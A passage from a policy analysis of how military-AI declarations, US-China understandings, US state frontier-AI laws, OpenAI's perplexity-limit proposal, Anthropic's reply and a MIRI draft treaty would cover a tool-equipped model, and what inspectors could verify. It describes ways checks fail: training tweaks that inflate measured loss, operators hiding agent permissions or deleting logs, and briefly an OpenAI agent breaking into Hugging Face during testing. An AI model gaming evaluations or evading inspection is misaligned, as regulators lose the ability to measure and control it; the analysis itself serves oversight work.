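The declaration concerns "military AI capabilities", which its introduction interprets very broadly to include weapons, systems that analyse intelligence or support commanders' decisions, and software for payroll and recruitment. It would therefore cover the targeting software that the UN characterisation leaves out. It applies wherever the capability comes from. It also asks countries to test these systems throughout their life cycles, so a new scaffold or sensor should prompt attention even if the weights stay the same.

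The declaration also asks that military AI have "explicit, well-defined uses". This could be its most demanding provision for general-purpose models, because an agent that can write software, search files and give orders has no single use to define. But each country decides what testing is appropriate and how narrowly to define a use. The declaration has no inspectors and does not require countries to report what they have deployed. A country could endorse it, describe an agent's use as "staff support" and keep giving the agent more tools.

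### Two understandings between the United States and China

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

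The statement covers a decision and doesn't mention models, systems or computation. If software could order a nuclear launch by itself, it would make no difference whether that ability came from training or from a cable connecting it to the launch system. But the two governments did not explain what human control requires. If software reported an incoming attack and gave a president six minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but might have nothing to base it on except the software's report.

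The understanding that Donald Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 seems broader than the 2024 statement but is less well documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The reports rely on his account, whereas the White House published the 2024 statement in writing.

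Bessent's wording leaves the scope uncertain. He spoke of "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said humans should be involved in any military decision it makes. Human involvement is a weaker condition than human control, and a small strike may not count as a major action.

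If the term "SI" limits the understanding to advanced AI, someone also has to decide how advanced a system must be and whether to count its tools. A definition based on function should avoid these questions. A cheap drone with a small image-recognition model could attack without human approval and still be outside the understanding because nobody would call it superintelligent.

### The last two settings of the hypothetical model

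In the fourth setting, an organisation connects the hypothetical model to live sensors and lets it give orders to people and machines. The table assumes that this organisation is civilian and that the machines are unarmed. In the fifth, a defence ministry uses the same assembly without adding any components.

| Instrument | 4. Live sensors and authority to give orders | 5. Use by a defence ministry |
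|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Applies if human rights could be at stake | Excluded |
| AI Act, rules for systems | Strict duties if the use is on the high-risk list | Excluded if the use is exclusively military |
| AI Act, rules for models | Developer has duties | Developer probably keeps them |
| A purpose test like the Chemical Weapons Convention's | Allowed if the purpose is peaceful | Prohibited if the purpose is |
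| UN characterisation of autonomous weapons | Not covered | Not covered until someone connects a weapon |
| Political declaration | Not covered | Covered if the country has endorsed it |
| US-China statement of 2024 | Not covered | Only for decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| US-China understanding of 2026 | Not covered | Possibly, for those two countries |

When the system is transferred to the ministry, only the user and the purpose change, so only a purpose test could make the ministry's use unlawful at that point. A capability test would give the same result in both settings. If the ministry then connected the system to an armed drone and let it attack without approval, the UN characterisation would cover the combination, but the AI Act and the convention would still exclude it.

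A system's authority to give orders to people is harder to deal with. Suppose the system picks a target and orders a soldier to fire. The soldier pulls the trigger, so the weapon engages the target with human intervention, and the UN characterisation probably doesn't apply. Under the 2026 understanding, the ministry could say that a human was involved, even though the soldier only carried out the system's decision. To rule this out, an agreement would have to specify who must make the decision, what information that person must have and whether they can refuse.

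## What proposed limits on frontier AI would count and what inspectors could check

Most laws and proposals for limiting the most advanced AI base their limits on something an inspector could measure before anyone uses the system. American legislators have mostly chosen training compute. OpenAI has suggested using a score that a model gets before its final stages of training. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued for regulating the developer, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a treaty based on counting chips and training runs. Each approach would require an inspector to establish a different fact, and few of these facts change when someone gives a finished model new tools.

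### Training compute in American law

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks) or other material modification.

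Counting all the stages together avoids one weakness of the EU's one-third rule, because a company can't stay below the limit by dividing its training into small steps. The law doesn't cover the hypothetical model, which was trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. The model would reach the threshold after another 7×10^25 FLOP of training, which would take the ten thousand chips that trained it about 81 days.

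A scaffold doesn't count toward the threshold, and an automated search for a better one probably doesn't either. Tools start to matter only once a model is over the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists, among the catastrophic risks, a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. No model can do that without some connection to a network, so a developer assessing this risk has to consider tools.

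New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act also defines a frontier model by training compute.

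The amendment changed who has the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how a revenue test replaced a compute test for "large frontier developers". Both states now set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. An inspector can check revenue in audited accounts much more easily than reconstruct a training run. But a laboratory with billions in investment and no revenue would avoid the extra duties, whatever it had built.

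Under Hochul's agreement with legislators, if an unaffiliated company has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is realistic, but it means that a report on an accident with a downloaded model might contain almost nothing about the tools involved.

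Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems before developers could put them on the market. The penalty for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The bill had not become law when AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) archived its text in February 2026, and Legisletter lists no step after its referral to a committee.

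The bill uses the word "system" throughout, but it defines an advanced AI system by the computation used to train it, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. A firm could connect a model trained with 9×10^25 operations to a laboratory robot, a bank account and a code interpreter, and the result would not count as an advanced AI system under the bill.

The word may matter more above the threshold. The bill counts anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as a developer, which arguably includes a firm that adds powerful tools to one. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) is enthusiastic about the bill and emphasises the duty to disclose information before deployment. If the department required developers to disclose information about the scaffold and tools as well as the training, its tests could be closer to the EU's Code of Practice than the definition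 suggests.

#### Checking the amount of training

An inspector can put a ceiling on training compute by multiplying three numbers:

maximum compute = number of chips × operations per second × seconds of running time

For the hypothetical model, this gives 10^4 × 10^15 × (3×10^6) = 3×10^25 FLOP. A real cluster would perform fewer operations, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Purchase records and electricity bills make it hard to hide ten thousand chips that ran for five weeks.

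It is harder to check what the chips were doing. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which from the outside looks much like an agent serving customers. Those operations count under SB 53 if the developer uses the results to change the weights, but probably not if an engineer uses them to improve a scaffold. An inspector who saw only that the chips were busy couldn't tell these uses apart.

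Training compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to train more efficiently. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), speaking personally, thinks these gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration and so considers OpenAI's measure better than compute alone.

### OpenAI's proposal to count perplexity

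In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

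To measure perplexity, a tester runs a model through a text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the text has four fragments. Model A gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 4 = 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8. Model B gave each fragment a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. A perplexity of 2 means that model B's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely fragments. Lower is better for both measures. Researchers usually quote the loss, which they also call log-perplexity.

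OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

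The measurement deliberately applies to the base model, which is the weights after the first large stage of training and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On this view, a scaffold or a tool can only draw out abilities the base model already has, so a limit on the base model would also indirectly limit what any system built on it could do.

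Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not set a first limit, name an inspector or specify a consequence for a developer that breaks the rules. Altman and Brockman would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

### Capability that perplexity leaves out

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

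凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists their approximate losses.

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

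The effect over several years is larger. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 and perhaps nothing else OpenAI released before 2026.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* directly estimates how much progress a limit would leave untouched. It uses a linear regression on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict capability, measured by an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch, from the base model's loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

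If the result applies to the leading laboratories, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a big effect for a limit on one number. Ivanov doubts, with good reason, that the slowdown would necessarily be that large. Developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else, and the 52% comes from a period when no limit forced them to.

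None of this involves new tools, which would not change the score either, because the test measures the model without a scaffold. The hypothetical model would therefore have the same perplexity in all five settings. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that the score "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", the credential that lets software use an outside service. Pachocki could reply that a limit on the base model still limits what the agent can do with the key. This may be right about hard mathematics, but it is much less convincing for a payment system, where a mediocre model can empty an account if someone gives it the authority.

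Kaplan also worries that limits on the first stage of training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of behaviour that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

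These objections are strongest against a limit based only on perplexity, which is not quite what OpenAI proposed. Pachocki's common limits would use perplexity "and other measurements", and he acknowledges that perplexity does not capture advances outside the first stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that even a simple perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

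Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tests of overall capability could measure what the model can do with tools, but only if the testers supplied the tools and a good scaffold.

### Whether an inspector could trust the score

In theory, perplexity is an attractive measure for inspectors. They bring a secret text, run the base model on it once and record the score, without having to make any judgement about dangerous uses.

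OpenAI's published numbers don't allow this yet, since each laboratory measures loss on its own code and only the slopes of the curves are comparable. The score also depends on how a model divides text into fragments. Both problems look fixable. Ivanov adjusted for how models divide text and measured every model on web pages, computer code and a miscellaneous set. The main result was much the same on all three, so the choice of text may matter less than critics of OpenAI's graph feared, at least for comparing many models at once.

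Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Developers now want their models' loss to be as low as possible, so they have every reason to measure it honestly, but under a limit they would want the number to look high. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives that letter a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite however capable it is. An inspector would notice this, but subtler changes to the training could add a few hundredths to the loss, which is the size of the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, without making the model less useful. Kaplan thinks a developer would lose almost nothing by making such changes.

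The score can be misleading even when nobody cheats, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it favors the right answer on all ten. The second gives the right answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets one wrong. Yet the second has the better loss, 0.10 against 0.51. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more general results of this kind for the architecture that most language models use. This is a reason not to read much into small differences in loss, though the problem usually matters less over millions of fragments, and loss has in practice fallen as models improved.

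The inspector would also have to confirm that the developer's products are built from the base model on the test computer, since a developer could submit an older one. This means following the training records from the base model to the finished weights, which is much more intrusive than running a test.

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover frontier AI companies, and that single models and particular uses are poor triggers for regulation. They suggested covering companies whose spending on AI research and development reaches a set level, such as $1 billion a year. They reasoned that training compute was already becoming a poor guide to capability because newer models gain so much from computation during use. Many of the dangers also come from how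 a company behaves, such as how well it protects its model weights and what it lets its own agents do. Banking regulators similarly supervise the whole bank rather than license each loan.

This approach has an advantage for tools. A covered developer would be responsible for its experimental agents as well as its products, so no one would have to determine whether a model had reached the market. Such a rule would plainly have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face during testing. It would also apply if the developer connected an old model to new equipment, whether or not that made it a new model.

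The main objection to an entity-based rule is that dangerous systems may come from developers it doesn't cover. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature warned that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The objection is stronger for tools added to an existing model. The automated search in *Darwin Gödel Machine* cost about $22,000, and a group that ran a similar search on downloaded weights would be far below a threshold of $1 billion in spending or $500 million in revenue. An entity-based rule could still make the original developer consider such groups before releasing the weights, but inspectors would have no reason under the rule to visit them.

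Accountants can establish how much a company spends, although people would argue about which salaries and chips count as AI research. It is harder to establish what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions and how it divides its computing power. The quality of oversight is a fact about systems, so no test of weights would reveal it. Anthropic produced these figures about itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include something similar.

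METR has already carried out a voluntary inspection of this kind. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Some of the removed material was hard even to describe, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen. Even though the company was willing to be inspected, the public still has to take much of the result on trust.

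### A treaty that counts chips and training runs

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To enforce these limits, countries would track AI chips and gather them in facilities open to inspection. These requirements would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

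The draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the first large run. Without this limit, countries could keep improving the powerful models that existed before the treaty, and Kaplan's figures suggest how far they might get. For the hypothetical model, the limit is one three-hundredth of the original training compute. The EU's one-third rule would let a company use a hundred times the draft's limit before it counted as a provider.

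A little arithmetic shows which limit is easier to enforce. Sixteen chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second manage 1.6×10^16 between them.

- Main limit: 10^24 ÷ (1.6×10^16) ≈ 6.3×10^7 seconds, or about two years
- Post-training limit: 10^23 ÷ (1.6×10^16) ≈ 6.3×10^6 seconds, or about 72 days

A group with an unregistered cluster just below the size limit would need two years at full speed, and much longer in practice, to break the first rule, but it could break the second within a few months. The draft's small-cluster rule is therefore much better at preventing new models than at preventing improvements to old ones.

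A scaffold uses no training operations, so neither limit applies to it, and an adapter trained with 3×10^22 FLOP would also be allowed. The draft does ban research that advances towards superintelligence, which might include work on agents that improve themselves. But inspectors would find it very hard to tell such research from ordinary software engineering, and would need to read people's code and perhaps interview them.

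Counting chips can detect the capability added by scaffolds that use far more computation on each problem, such as LATS, because they need more chips. If the large clusters are in monitored buildings, inspectors could limit how much computation a system uses as well as how much went into training it. Such a limit would do little about a single agent whose added capability comes from a valuable password.

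### Facts about a model and facts about a system

The table compares what an inspector could check about a trained model with what there is to check about a deployed system.

| Fact | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, running time, electricity and training records | Running a model can look like training it |
| Identity of the weights | Checksum of the file | An adapter changes the model and leaves the file alone |
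| Location of chips | Inventory and visits | The same chips can do harmless or forbidden work |
| Configuration | Prompts, settings and software on the server | The operator can change it after the visit |
| Tool permissions | Credentials, and attempts at forbidden actions | A person can carry out the action for the system |
| Connected data | Connections and sample searches | The important data may be somewhere else |
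| Logs | Comparison with the records of outside services | The operator can delete or omit entries |

The first three facts change slowly. The total for a training run that used 3×10^25 operations last year can't change now, and moving ten thousand chips requires trucks. The last four facts can change within hours. For example, an engineer could remove an agent's access to a weapons database before an inspection and restore it that evening. Only a record that the operator can't alter or an inspector who is always on site would reveal this, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's plan for resident evaluators.

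Checksums work well for confirming that a model file is unchanged. They are less useful when the file does change, since rounding the weights to save memory produces a new checksum but nearly the same model. Inspectors could also compare behaviour. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues showed in *DiFR* (2025) that a tester with a trusted copy of a model can check whether a server is running it by comparing the text that each produces. The method could detect heavy rounding of the weights within about 300 tokens of output. A remote inspector may therefore soon be able to verify which model is answering, but the comparison would not reveal which tools or other systems the model's answers can control.

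Deployed systems are also harder to inspect because there can be so many of them. Suppose an agreement allows a model but forbids connecting it to certain equipment, and the model runs in 10,000 systems. Inspectors pick 100 of them at random. If 100 of the 10,000 break the rule, the chance of missing every one is about 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. If only five break it, the chance is about 0.99^5 ≈ 95%. For the model's weights, inspectors can establish what the developer released by checking the original file once, however many copies exist. Random inspections could still deter ordinary companies, which have a reputation to lose, but they are a poor way to find the few systems that matter most. They also require a complete list of the systems, which nobody has for an open-weight model.

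Inspecting a deployed system also risks exposing secrets. An inspector can verify the checksum of a valuable weights file without being able to use the weights, but reading a system's configuration reveals what its owner does with it. A bank's agent might reveal its customers' accounts, and a defence ministry's might reveal which targets it is watching. If Anthropic was unwilling to publish evidence that could help its competitors, a ministry is very unlikely to show its logs to inspectors from a rival country.

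#### Disagreement about feasibility

Scher and colleagues believed their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in 2025, but warned that better algorithms could undermine it. Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues were more cautious in a RAND study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower protections. They concluded that countries could eventually be confident in such checks, but that some of the technology didn't exist yet or hadn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it.

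Part of the disagreement is about what the rules require. MIRI's draft mostly covers where the chips are and whether they are being used for large-scale training. Inspectors can check much of that with inventories and visits, but this would be an enormous intrusion into the computing industry. Baker and colleagues also wanted to verify rules about deployment without exposing confidential work, which requires equipment that can prove what a chip has run while hiding the details. Both studies concentrate on large collections of chips, but a capable open-weight model connected to one dangerous machine may need fewer than 16 chips.

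For such a system, it may be more practical to inspect the machine it controls. There are far fewer missile launchers, power stations and laboratory robots than copies of a popular model, and they can't be duplicated by downloading. Their control software can keep its own record of who sent each command and whether a person approved it, and can block unapproved commands. An inspector at a power station could check all this without seeing the model's weights, and the result would be the same whether the commands came from GPT-6.2, the hypothetical model or a program without AI.
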